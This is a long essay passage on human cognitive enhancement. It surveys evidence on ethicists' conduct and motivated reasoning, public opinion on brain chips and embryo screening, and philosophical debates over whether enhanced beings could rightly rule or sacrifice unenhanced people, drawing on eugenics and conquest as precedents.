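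If moral reasoning improved conduct, professional ethicists ought to behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a series of studies that they review in *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014). They mainly compared ethicists with other philosophers, who have a similar education and presumably similar intelligence. They consulted voting and library records, listened for slamming doors at conferences, and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students.

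The ethicists behaved no better than other philosophers. They answered 62 per cent of the emails, compared with 59 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the library books that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books. Across 17 measures, Schwitzgebel and Rust counted lapses in 20.8 per cent of about 8,500 observations of ethicists and 21.1 per cent of about 9,600 observations of other philosophers. If these observations are representative, the ethicists' true lapse rate is probably between 1.5 percentage points lower and 0.8 points higher than that of other philosophers.

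Ethicists held stricter moral opinions than other professors, most noticeably about meat. Sixty per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors in other subjects. Ethicists were somewhat more likely to say they never ate it. Surveys of German-speaking and Chinese professors have since given broadly similar results, with vegetarianism again a partial exception.

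Slamming a door is much less serious than exploiting people, and ethicists might behave better in ways that are harder to count. A selection effect could also hide some improvement if people who struggle to be good are drawn to studying ethics.

Experiments with students largely avoid that problem. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign that the effect faded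 during the two months of data.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), by the same team, found a similar result. The team gave 730 students an argument for vegetarianism and showed half of them film from factory farms. Meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases. The fall may have been greater among those who saw the film, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from reasoning and how much from pity.

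These experiments suggest that an argument can change what people do when it appeals to something they already care about and is easy to act on. Most students dislike the thought of animals suffering, and they can buy a bean burrito at the same counter as a beef one. Enhanced people would have to make a much greater sacrifice to act on an argument that they should give up half their political influence. The classes also gave students a new argument, not greater intelligence, so the results are relevant to enhancement only if more intelligent people would find such arguments for themselves and take them seriously.

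### Better reasons or better excuses?

Greater intelligence might instead make people better at defending what they already want to believe. Perkins, Farady and Bushey (1991), in *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence*, asked people to think through disputed public questions and counted the reasons they gave. People with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side, but no more for the other side.

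In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested the stronger claim that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. They showed some of their 1,111 American participants the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is by far the largest number. As one would expect, numerate people were more likely to see that the users had done worse.

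Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People were more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the most numerate. Kahan's explanation was that numerate people checked the figures carefully only when they disliked their first impression.

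This finding became famous but has not held up well. In *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, Emil Persson (unrelated to the philosopher) and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on a large scale, with an analysis planned in advance. People still tended to favour answers that suited their politics, but the team found no good evidence that this tendency grew with numeracy, as the theory predicts it should. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. It is therefore doubtful that more able people are more biased about politics, but these studies give no reason to think that ability removes the bias.

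Ability doesn't seem to help people notice their own biases either. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described common thinking errors to participants, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and asked how prone they and other people were to each one. Participants tended to think others were more prone to the errors, and those with higher cognitive ability thought so at least as strongly as the rest. Some of this confidence may be justified, since more able people do avoid certain errors more often. But when the researchers tested participants on the errors, those who thought they were at least as biased as others did no better than the rest.

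An enhanced woman who wanted to treat other people fairly would still need critics who could follow her reasoning. If only other enhanced people could follow it, her critics might share the interests that biased it.

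## Why do people fear a population of superior beings?

In opinion surveys, people mostly fear that enhancement would be unfair. In 2016 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,726 adults about a brain chip that would give healthy people much better concentration and information processing. Sixty-nine per cent said the idea worried them, while 34 per cent were enthusiastic (people could be both). Seventy-three per cent expected inequality to increase because only the wealthy could get the chip at first. Most also expected people with chips to feel superior to those without them.

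In a second survey of 10,260 adults, published in 2022, 56 per cent thought widespread use of such chips would be bad for society and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Fifty-seven per cent expected it to widen the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans, and 10 per cent expected it to narrow it. The 2016 question gave people a reason to expect inequality and the later one did not, so the drop from 73 to 57 per cent doesn't show that people had become less worried about it.

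Many people would use the technology anyway, and parents can enhance their children even if they dislike the competition this creates. Michelle Meyer and colleagues, in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023), asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could screen their embryos safely and for free. Thirty-eight per cent were more likely than not to use screening to improve a child's chance of getting into a top university. In Pew's second survey, 60 per cent thought people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became common.

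Writers on enhancement have predicted much worse than unfairness, including the loss of equal rights, slavery and war.

### Do equal rights depend on people being alike?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks enhancement could destroy the belief in equal rights. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) argues that this belief rests on the observation that people around the world are not very different from one another. In 1776 white men with property denied political rights to women and Black Americans, whom they thought deficient in intelligence or temperament. On Fukuyama's account, rights spread as people learned that these groups were not deficient. But rich parents would be the first to buy genetic improvements for their children, and over time this could create real differences in such traits between groups. Thomas Jefferson wrote shortly before his death in 1826 that most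 people had not been born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama borrows this image to warn that biotechnology could breed both kinds of people.

In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) wrote that equal rights rest on a shared human essence that outweighs differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence. If the essence outweighs intelligence, it is hard to see why a gain in intelligence would destroy it. Two Americans whose IQs differ by 50 points already have one vote each. Fukuyama answers that human traits are too entangled for anyone to change just one. He thinks people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. This is a reason to worry about side effects, but the genetic correlations measured so far are small enough that an enhanced person's temperament would stay well within the ordinary range.

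Bostrom (2004), in a reply also called *Transhumanism*, argued that beings without a human essence can matter in themselves, since the welfare of some animals matters. He thinks moral progress has largely consisted of learning not to discriminate on irrelevant grounds.

In *The Case for Enhancing People*, Ronald Bailey (2011) objects that slavery, aristocracy and legal inequality between the sexes were common when nobody was enhanced. Human biology has hardly changed in the past two centuries, so a change in political ideals must explain the spread of rights. He adds that the law in liberal societies already applies equally to brilliant and stupid people.

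The order of events supports Bailey. Fukuyama credits modern anthropology and molecular biology with showing how alike people are, but the United States abolished slavery in 1865, before either could have had much influence. Fukuyama himself says scientific racism was flourishing there half a century later.

Jefferson separated rights from ability. In 1809 he wrote to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who had sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers. He said of Black people that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people or their property. Under this principle, unenhanced people would keep their rights however far behind they fell. But Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people during his life, so believing the principle was not enough to make him act on it.

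### Slavery or slaughter

Three lawyers, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), predict in *Protecting the Endangered Human* that cloning will lead to attempts at making better children, and that successful attempts will lead to a new species. They think its members would probably regard ordinary people as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might foresee this and kill the new species' members first. Because of this danger of genocide, the lawyers want a treaty that would require governments to ban starting a pregnancy with a deliberately edited embryo. Their draft would not cover embryo selection, drugs or brain implants.

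The two parts of the prediction need separate support. Annas and colleagues expect enhanced people to feel contempt for ordinary people, but they support this with scenarios by the geneticist Lee Silver and the novelist Nancy Kress, which are not evidence. A first strike by ordinary people is easier to explain, because it requires only fear. A group that expects an attack may have reason to strike first, even if the other side never planned to attack.

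Annas and colleagues also hold that human rights depend on belonging to the human species. In *Humanism for personhood*, the sociologist James Hughes (2004) replies that rights belong to persons, beings that can think, feel and be aware of themselves over time. An enhanced woman and her unenhanced neighbour would both be persons, so they would have the same rights even if they belonged to different species. Hughes calls the opposing view "human-racism" and would extend rights to great apes and to any machines that qualified as persons.

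Hughes's test excludes some human beings, including fetuses and the brain-dead. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *The trouble with transhumanism* (2006) objects that this abandons the equal value of all human life. The objection also matters for unenhanced people, because if rights depend on mental abilities, somebody has to decide how much ability is enough, and enhanced people might want to raise the requirement. Unenhanced people who pass the test are protected only if the threshold stays where it is and abilities above it bring no further rights.

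Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) gives a more practical reply. The tallest 90 per cent of people could already join together and enslave the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't. Every society contains many groups that could destroy the rest if they combined, and laws and institutions keep the peace without requiring equal abilities. Bostrom also doubts that there would be two distinct kinds of people. He expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, whose abilities would overlap with those of the unenhanced.

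The overlap between the groups would depend on the size of the gain. Suppose every enhanced person gained the same number of IQ points and the standard deviation within each group stayed at 15. The two distributions would overlap by 82 per cent with a gain of 7 points, 32 per cent with 30 points, and only 10 per cent with 50 points. Bostrom's continuum is therefore a safe assumption for any enhancement now on sale, but with very large gains it would exist only if many people had gains of intermediate size.

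Tall people are also an unusually harmless example, because they don't go to separate schools, marry only one another or think of themselves as a people. Enhanced people would be more dangerous if they did these things.

### Two classes that stop marrying each other

Silver (1998), in *It's not the meek who will inherit*, describes how such a group might form without anyone intending harm. He imagines the United States in 2350, where about a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes that their families have accumulated over generations. The GenRich control the economy and the media and send their children to private schools. Everyone else, the "Naturals", works in low-paid jobs, and the state schools teach their children only the skills those jobs need.

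In Silver's imagined future, GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals, which would waste an expensive genetic inheritance. Of the few mixed couples, 90 per cent are infertile, mainly because their genes have become incompatible. Scientists in this future predict that the two groups will be separate species by the end of the millennium. Silver expects parents rather than governments to cause this split, because they want their own children to be healthy and successful. The GenRich would dominate the Naturals even if none of them wished the Naturals harm.

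Much of the scenario depends on price. Silver argues that governments couldn't stop the technology because a clinic would need only small equipment and simple chemicals, and could operate as a small business anywhere. But if it were that cheap to provide, it is unclear why nine tenths of Americans would still lack it after three centuries. Patents, licensing or a steady supply of costlier improvements could keep the price up. The Naturals might also fall so far behind that they could afford very little, as Silver describes, but the poor could vote for public provision long before that point.

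Enhanced and unenhanced people are less likely to become separate species than to separate socially. Embryo selection adds no new genes, so it gives no reason to expect infertility between the two groups. Synthetic genes or extra chromosomes could cause it. Even then, the historian Jamie Bronstein (2010) suggests in *Book review* that species boundaries may matter less once most reproduction happens in a laboratory. Bronstein is arguing against Nicholas Agar, who also fears a division into two species. A laboratory that could add a chromosome could perhaps help a mixed couple have a child, but schools, housing and snobbery could still keep the two groups from meeting.

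Both enhanced and unenhanced people could come to believe that the enhanced are superior. In These Times' *All Too Human*, a review of Fukuyama's book, describes a future in which enhanced people see themselves as natural aristocrats and everyone else accepts a lower place as the result of inferior DNA. It would be easy to rule people who accepted their place for that reason without using force.

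### Could the two kinds share a society?

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that if some people were radically enhanced and others were not, the result could be tyranny. His concern doesn't extend to moderate enhancement, and he had earlier defended parents' freedom to enhance their children. In his *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he writes that there is "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman". However, he suggests that radically enhanced children might regard their own parents as "contemptibly primitive".

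Agar doubts that Hughes's idea of personhood would protect anyone, because people seldom live by the morality philosophers recommend. He thinks even enhanced people with sophisticated moral theories might treat others badly, according to *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), a summary of his argument from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

One such theory derives morality from an agreement, in which people accept rules because each of them can harm the others and all of them gain from peace. The philosopher John Rawls made the agreement fairer by imagining that people choose the rules without knowing their own position in society, so they would protect the worst off in case they were among them. Agar replies that enhanced people might not agree to ignore their enhancements. They could instead offer the unenhanced the kind of bargain guide dogs get, with food and shelter in return for their services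 but no equal rights.

Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's intelligence along with their wealth and class, so enhanced people who bargained knowing they were enhanced would be rejecting his theory. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he also assumed that people's abilities are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Agar worries about a society where that assumption is false, and Rawls didn't design his theory for such a society.

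A morality that aims at the best total outcome might not protect unenhanced people either. Enhanced people who could expect to live for centuries would have many more years to lose, so they might think it justified to test risky treatments on people with shorter lives. *Citizen Cyborg* reports that Agar admits this may be fanciful, since human beings, unlike laboratory animals, can argue and fight back.

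Agar doesn't have to show that any of this is probable, because he places the burden of proof on those who want radical enhancement. A paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, objects that he overlooks the difference between permissible and impermissible harm. For example, a new colleague who wins the promotion you wanted has harmed your interests without wronging you. The paper adds that people who were also morally enhanced would be unlikely to wrong anyone. The distinction is sound, but the second point depends on a moral enhancement that nobody has invented.

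### Did conquerors win because they were more intelligent?

People who fear a superior population usually cite colonial conquest as the precedent. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in the middle of his army of tens of thousands. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond attributes this to steel weapons, horses, ships, writing and disease. Smallpox had probably reached the Inca empire before Pizarro and killed the previous emperor, whose death set off a civil war between his sons. In Mexico, Hernán Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards at the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule.

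Diamond traces these advantages to geography, chiefly to the plants and animals that people in each region could domesticate. Nobody has intelligence test scores for sixteenth-century Spaniards or Incas, but the Spaniards plainly didn't need to be more intelligent than the Incas. Pizarro couldn't read, and his men used steel that other people had invented.

Other conquerors were less learned than the people they defeated. Roman families bought educated Greek slaves to teach their children and treat their illnesses. The Mongols completed their conquest of Song China in 1279, although the Chinese probably had the most advanced technology in the world, including printing and gunpowder. The Mongols' strengths were cavalry, organisation and skill at putting captured engineers to work.

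Conquest therefore provides little evidence that intelligence itself brings domination, but it does show that a gap in weapons and organisation can. Highly enhanced people might open such a gap by inventing things faster. In the past, the weaker side could sometimes catch up by copying the stronger. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia with a modern navy. Unenhanced people could copy or buy enhanced people's inventions, but they might not be able to invent the next ones.

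### Was inferior intelligence a reason or an excuse?

Slaveholders often claimed that the people they enslaved were less intelligent. The historian Eric Williams thought planters adopted slavery because they wanted cheap labour, and only later made this claim to justify it. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) he wrote, "Slavery was not born of racism: rather, racism was the consequence of slavery." Winthrop Jordan disagreed in *White over Black* (1968), arguing that English contempt for Africans and the growth of slavery had reinforced each other from early on.

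The colonies' laws fit Williams's view better. Early defenders of slavery in Virginia justified it partly on the grounds that Africans were not Christians. When enslaved people began to convert, the colony passed a law in 1667 declaring that baptism would not free them. In 1740 South Carolina made it an offence to teach enslaved people to write, which would have been pointless if their owners had thought them incapable of learning. Even as an excuse, belief in Black inferiority did harm, because it made slavery easier for white people to tolerate and helped to justify segregation for a century after slavery ended.

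The claim was more central to eugenics, the movement to improve populations by controlling who had children. In the early twentieth century, doctors and officials used supposed low intelligence, or "feeble-mindedness", to choose their victims. Virginia wanted to sterilise one of them, a young woman named Carrie Buck, as the feeble-minded daughter of a feeble-minded mother. The United States Supreme Court approved the sterilisation in 1927 by eight votes to one. Buck said she had become pregnant after being raped. Her daughter, whom officials had also judged defective, later made her school's honour roll.

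American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000, most often for "congenital feeble-mindedness", and in 1940 and 1941 it murdered tens of thousands of disabled people in gas chambers. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay by a supporter of letting parents choose their children's genes, notes that eugenics also had support among progressives, socialists, Protestant clergy and scientists. Few people outside the Catholic Church, the British Labour Party and some liberal individualists objected on moral grounds.

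According to the same essay, some eugenicists changed their justification when the science turned against them but kept the policy. They had first defended sterilisation as a way to remove bad genes. Geneticists then showed how slowly this would work for recessive conditions, which appear only in people who inherit two copies of a gene. If a gene starts at frequency *q*₀ and nobody with two copies has children, its frequency after *n* generations is:

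*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *n* *q*₀)

A condition that affects one person in 10,000 has a gene frequency of one in 100. Halving that frequency would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, because nearly all copies of the gene are in healthy carriers. Eugenicists who accepted this could still argue that the children of "undesirable" people would be a burden on society.

Eugenics is the closest precedent for the mistreatment of people whom others consider less intelligent. The difference in intelligence didn't have to be real, since officials relied on crude tests and prejudice. Eugenics also weakens Bailey's claim that liberal institutions would protect the unenhanced. He is right that such institutions have increasingly restrained powerful groups, but the United States had elections, courts and a bill of rights when it sterilised Carrie Buck. Sweden was a democracy too, and its sterilisation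 programme lasted until the 1970s.

### When the successful minority is the victim

Enhanced people would at first be a small minority, and successful minorities have often been persecuted. In *World on Fire* (2003), the legal scholar Amy Chua describes ethnic minorities that dominate a country's economy and become targets when a politician turns the majority against them. In 1972 Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asians, who ran much of the country's trade, 90 days to leave. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed teachers, doctors and other educated people as enemies of the revolution.

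These cases support the less famous half of Annas and colleagues' prediction, that ordinary people would attack first. The victims' commercial success and education didn't protect them, because they didn't control the army or the police. The first enhanced children would be in a similar position, and their parents might respond by keeping them together in their own schools and neighbourhoods, which is how Silver's two classes begin.

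## Would enhanced beings have a right to rule or sacrifice others?

George Annas and his colleagues predicted slavery and slaughter, which would wrong the victims. Some philosophers have considered the more disturbing possibility that highly enhanced people might be entitled to use everyone else, roughly as most people think humans may use animals. Whether this could be true depends on what determines a being's moral status, meaning how much its interests and claims count morally in their own right.

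### Does moral status rise with mental ability?

Most people think a person counts for more morally than a sheep, and that a sheep counts for something while a rock does not. Fewer have asked whether anything could count for more than a person. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, Buchanan (2009) doubts that anything could. On his threshold model, a person is any being that can act on reasons and take part in holding others to account, and all persons have the same moral status. John Rawls compared this kind of equality to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. If Buchanan is right, enhanced people would be more capable, but their lives and rights would count as much as anyone else's.

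On a graded model, moral status rises with mental ability, so enhanced people would count for more than unenhanced ones. The model would also rank existing people, since their abilities already differ. If status followed IQ, a hospital with two patients and one ventilator would have a moral reason to save the physicist rather than the bus driver. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, knows of nobody who thinks that people's protection from being sacrificed should vary in proportion to such abilities. Anyone who claimed higher status for enhanced people would have to explain why 30 IQ points gained through enhancement matter morally when 30 inherited points do not.

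The threshold model avoids ranking most adults, but like Hughes's test of personhood, it leaves some human beings below the line, because some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to act on reasons. Most people think it could be right to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human life, but wrong to kill a disabled person with similar mental abilities for the same purpose. McMahan argues that nobody has managed to reconcile these beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes several responses. Philosophers can choose an attribute that more human beings have, extend full status to the others by courtesy, or base status on being human. The last would protect every unenhanced person, but McMahan points out that if species matters, a new species of enhanced beings might rank above ours.

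*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) describes another objection to thresholds, from the philosopher Stan Husi. A being just above the threshold would lose most of its protection if its abilities fell slightly, but would gain no protection however much they rose. Husi finds this asymmetry too great to believe. Some moral rules do work this way, though. Anyone who understands what a promise is has a duty to keep the ones they make, and a brilliant lawyer's duty is no stronger than a plumber's.

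David DeGrazia tentatively favors an account of moral status without ranks. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that, on DeGrazia's interests model, all beings that can feel have the same status, but some have more or stronger interests. A rescuer should normally save a man before a dog because the man has more to lose. This model would give unenhanced people equal status but wouldn't guarantee them equal treatment, because enhanced people who lived for centuries would have still more to lose.

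### Could anything rank above a person?

Nicholas Agar believes post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, are possible even though all living people are equal. Agar (2013), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, compares personhood to the intermediate class in a Spanish school. Students in the class vary a good deal, and small improvements don't move anyone out of it, but a large enough improvement moves a student into the advanced class. All living people might likewise belong to one class, with another above it that nobody has reached.

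Buchanan objects that nobody can say what would qualify a being for the higher class, that of post-persons. Agar replies that we should expect this, because anyone who really understood the kind of reasoning that made a being a post-person could do some of it, and would therefore be a post-person. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which a person can understand properly only if they can carry out the main steps of the proof.

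This explains why we might fail to recognise a higher moral status, but it gives no reason to believe that one exists. Agar infers that from the cases we know. Rocks have no moral status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. These three levels fall within the range of mental ability we have observed, and he sees no upper limit to how far reasoning could improve. He therefore thinks there is probably a higher level.

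Three cases are not many, and each of the two steps up adds a new ability, first to feel and then to give and answer reasons. Strengthening these abilities might not produce another step. In England, people can face criminal charges from the age of 10 and vote from 18, but that is no reason to expect a new set of rights at 60. McMahan, who thinks a higher status is possible, concedes that merely strengthening existing abilities would probably not be enough. He suggests that enhancement might produce new ones, such as directly experiencing another person's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

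McMahan defines "supra-persons" as beings whose mental abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. That is far beyond the enhancements people now discuss, and even a gain of 50 IQ points would fall well short of it.

Agar also thinks we should accept the verdict of sincere beings who reason much better than we do. He finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but believes it because better mathematicians say so. But David Wasserman thinks that even people who believe in objective moral truths should hesitate to assume that experts can work them out the way mathematicians work out mathematical ones. He also doubts that enhanced beings would conclude in good faith that they ranked above us.

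In the mathematical example, a teacher can use three lines to convince a doubtful student that 0.999… equals 1: if *x* = 0.999…, then 10*x* = 9.999…, so 9*x* = 9 and *x* = 1. Post-persons couldn't prove their status to us this way, because by Agar's own account we couldn't follow the proof. They would also benefit from the conclusion. Agar appeals to the philosopher Michael Smith, whose examples of moral progress include growing agreement about slavery, democracy, and the rights of women and workers. In each case, people came to reject a ranking that had benefited the people who made it.

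Michael Hauskeller doubts that radical enhancement would raise moral status. He thinks people mostly use "moral status" as shorthand for differences in ability that strike them as morally relevant. A rock has no moral status because it can't feel or think, so nobody can hurt or kill it. If he is right, one has to ask how a particular new ability would change what others may do to the person who has it. For example, being able to memorise a 20-volume dictionary in a few minutes would not make a stab wound more painful.

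### When could higher beings sacrifice lower ones?

If some beings did have a higher status, McMahan thinks the difference would show in emergencies. Few people believe that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences. He imagines that everyone agrees it is permissible only when there is no other way to save about 1,000 other innocent people from being murdered. It might then be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

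If a supra-person's life counted *w* times as much as an ordinary one, these limits would be 1,000/*w* and 1,000*w*. A limit of 900 supra-persons makes *w* about 1.11, which puts the other limit at 1,111 ordinary people, close to McMahan's lower figure. His higher figure makes *w* 2, so saving 500 supra-persons would be enough. Either way, the difference would affect what someone should do only in a massacre or something like it, and most unenhanced people would never notice it.

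Agar fears much more frequent sacrifices. Besides emergencies, he describes "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing one being would bring others a large benefit. Doctors may not perform lethal experiments on a healthy woman, even to cure a common disease, but many people think researchers may perform them on rhesus monkeys. Post-persons might have diseases of their own, and human beings, as their closest relatives, would make the best experimental subjects.

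Whether they could permissibly do this depends on why it is wrong to experiment on the woman. One explanation is that she can act on reasons, which would still be true after post-persons appeared. Agar prefers the explanation that nobody involved has a higher status than she does. If he is right, she would lose her protection when a higher being appeared, even though she had not changed. His evidence is that people already sacrifice lower beings to benefit higher ones, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to help patients.

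These examples fit both explanations equally well. Carrots and monkeys rank below the beings that benefit, but they also can't act on reasons as a person can. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a case in which someone permissibly sacrificed a reasoning being to benefit a higher one, and no such case exists. Agar's inference therefore gives little support to the step the danger depends on.

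He also argues from our treatment of animals that unenhanced people would get little in return. Monkeys are used in research on Parkinson's disease, but a doctor who gave the resulting treatment to a monkey before a human patient would be in trouble. Similarly, unenhanced people might benefit from post-persons' research only after every post-person had been treated.

Agar assumes that post-persons would never do anything wrong, so he thinks the people they sacrificed would have a complaint only against whoever created them. He compares this to a climate disaster in which officials share out the remaining food fairly but some people still starve. The people starving should blame the earlier generations who caused the shortage. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, and the harm would be so great, Agar concludes that even a moderate chance of producing them makes it wrong to go ahead.

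### Would it be wrong to create them?

Thomas Douglas is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he argues that Agar's comparison with animals is mistaken. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but people often mistreat monkeys, and Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. The relevant comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only as morality allows. In that world, a laboratory that used monkeys might owe them spacious housing, pain relief and a long retirement, and monkeys in general might be no worse off than if there were no people. Agar doesn't discuss how much compensation morality would require.

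The conclusion therefore depends on the reader's view of animal experiments. Someone who thinks these experiments are wrong can't use them as evidence of what post-persons could rightly do to us. Someone who thinks they are right because people are more intelligent than monkeys should be more worried, since post-persons could give the same reason for experimenting on us. McMahan thinks it suspiciously convenient to suppose that status rises with ability until it reaches our level and then stops.

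Douglas adds that creating post-persons could be right even if it left ordinary people worse off. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world that contains only animals. The animals would suffer for it, but many of the humans would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't obvious that the observer should leave humans out. Post-persons might have better lives than any of ours, which would be a reason to create them. Ingmar Persson, who elsewhere argues alongside Savulescu for moral enhancement, makes a similar objection in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013). He accuses Agar of assuming that what is bad for ordinary people is bad overall, without showing that the benefits to post-persons wouldn't outweigh the harm.

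Whether the benefits could outweigh the harms depends partly on a dispute in population ethics. Many people think there is a strong reason not to harm those who exist, but little or no reason to create someone merely because she would be happy. A couple who decide against having a child do nothing wrong, however happy the child would have been. If this view is right, the good lives of post-persons would not count in favour of creating them, and so could not offset the harm to everyone else. Persson and Douglas can answer that a world with no happy people would surely be missing something.

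Douglas's argument is stronger if post-persons are enhanced versions of people who already exist. They would benefit by becoming harder to sacrifice, and if everyone were enhanced, nobody would lose protection. But anyone who couldn't afford the enhancement or didn't want it would still lose protection. Most people believe that a town may not conscript a few residents for lethal experiments even if the total benefit would be enormous, so adding up benefits will not persuade them that they may make their neighbours easier to sacrifice.

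### Would better beings look after us?

In *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, Parker Crutchfield argues that we ought to create post-persons for our own sake. The paper starts with people widely admired for their goodness, such as Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector in Lvov who hid a group of Jews in the sewers from May 1943 until July 1944. Socha took their money at first, but soon made it his mission to save them, and risked his life to bring them food, medicine and prayer books. Crutchfield argues that moral post-persons would be at least as good as the best human beings, who put others' interests before their own, so they would sooner sacrifice themselves for us than sacrifice us for their own benefit. They might also prevent disasters that we are too selfish or disorganised to prevent.

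One objection is that Socha risked his life for other human beings and might not have done so for chimpanzees. Crutchfield replies that concern for others seems to widen as status rises. Dogs care about few other beings, if any, while some people devote their lives to protecting animals. But other members of our species run factory farms.

Crutchfield's conclusion follows mainly from his definition of a moral post-person as someone morally far superior to us. It doesn't show that any real procedure would produce such a being. He expects cognitive enhancement to be one route, but agreeableness is almost uncorrelated with intelligence, so a laboratory trying to create a Socha might create someone very intelligent without being morally superior.

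It might also be hard to tell the difference. Crutchfield's other main example is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities, where volunteers share homes with people who have intellectual disabilities. In 2020 L'Arche published an inquiry that found Vanier had manipulated at least six women into sexual relationships. People who had worked closely with him for decades had admired him.

Vojin Rakić goes further than Crutchfield in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own* (2014). He argues that morally enhanced post-persons would probably protect us, because even ordinary people have qualms about wiping out other species, and post-persons might feel they owed us something for creating them. If they still decided to annihilate us, he thinks their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to survive.

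That doesn't follow from Rakić's definition of moral enhancement, which is a stronger inclination to act as one believes one ought to. People can have terrible beliefs about what they ought to do. A man who believes that his nation must exterminate another, but can't bring himself to take part, would do more harm if he acted on his beliefs more reliably. Rakić's conclusion requires post-persons to have better moral beliefs as well as greater resolve, and their wanting us dead wouldn't prove that their beliefs were better.

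Gray instead ranks radically enhanced people below us, because he bases moral status on vulnerability and thinks they would be harder to hurt. He expects them to control their own moods and pain, perhaps with light-sensitive proteins and optical fibres in the brain. But on this view, a woman born without the ability to feel pain would presumably also count for less than her sister, and a serene man for less than an anxious one, which is hard to accept. Vulnerability is a good reason to give someone more help, but that doesn't require giving anyone else a lower status.

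### Does superior intelligence give a right to rule?

Enhanced people could claim authority over others without claiming their own lives matter more. Parents, for example, have authority over their children, whose lives matter as much as their own, and usually justify it by saying they know better.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving every adult a vote but giving educated people more than one. British university graduates had a second vote until Parliament abolished it in 1948. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to do it. A passenger who knows the roads better than the driver is not entitled to take the wheel. Estlund argues that authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept,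 and that they will not agree about who is wise.

Buchanan worries that unenhanced people could keep their equal status and still lose some of their rights. Gray explains Buchanan's comparison with a card game. Bridge players may leave out someone who can't play bridge, only a simple children's game such as Go Fish. Enhanced people might exclude the unenhanced in the same way if they organised work and politics around abilities that the unenhanced lacked. But unlike someone left out of a bridge game, who can go home, an unenhanced person still has to live under the laws and find a job.

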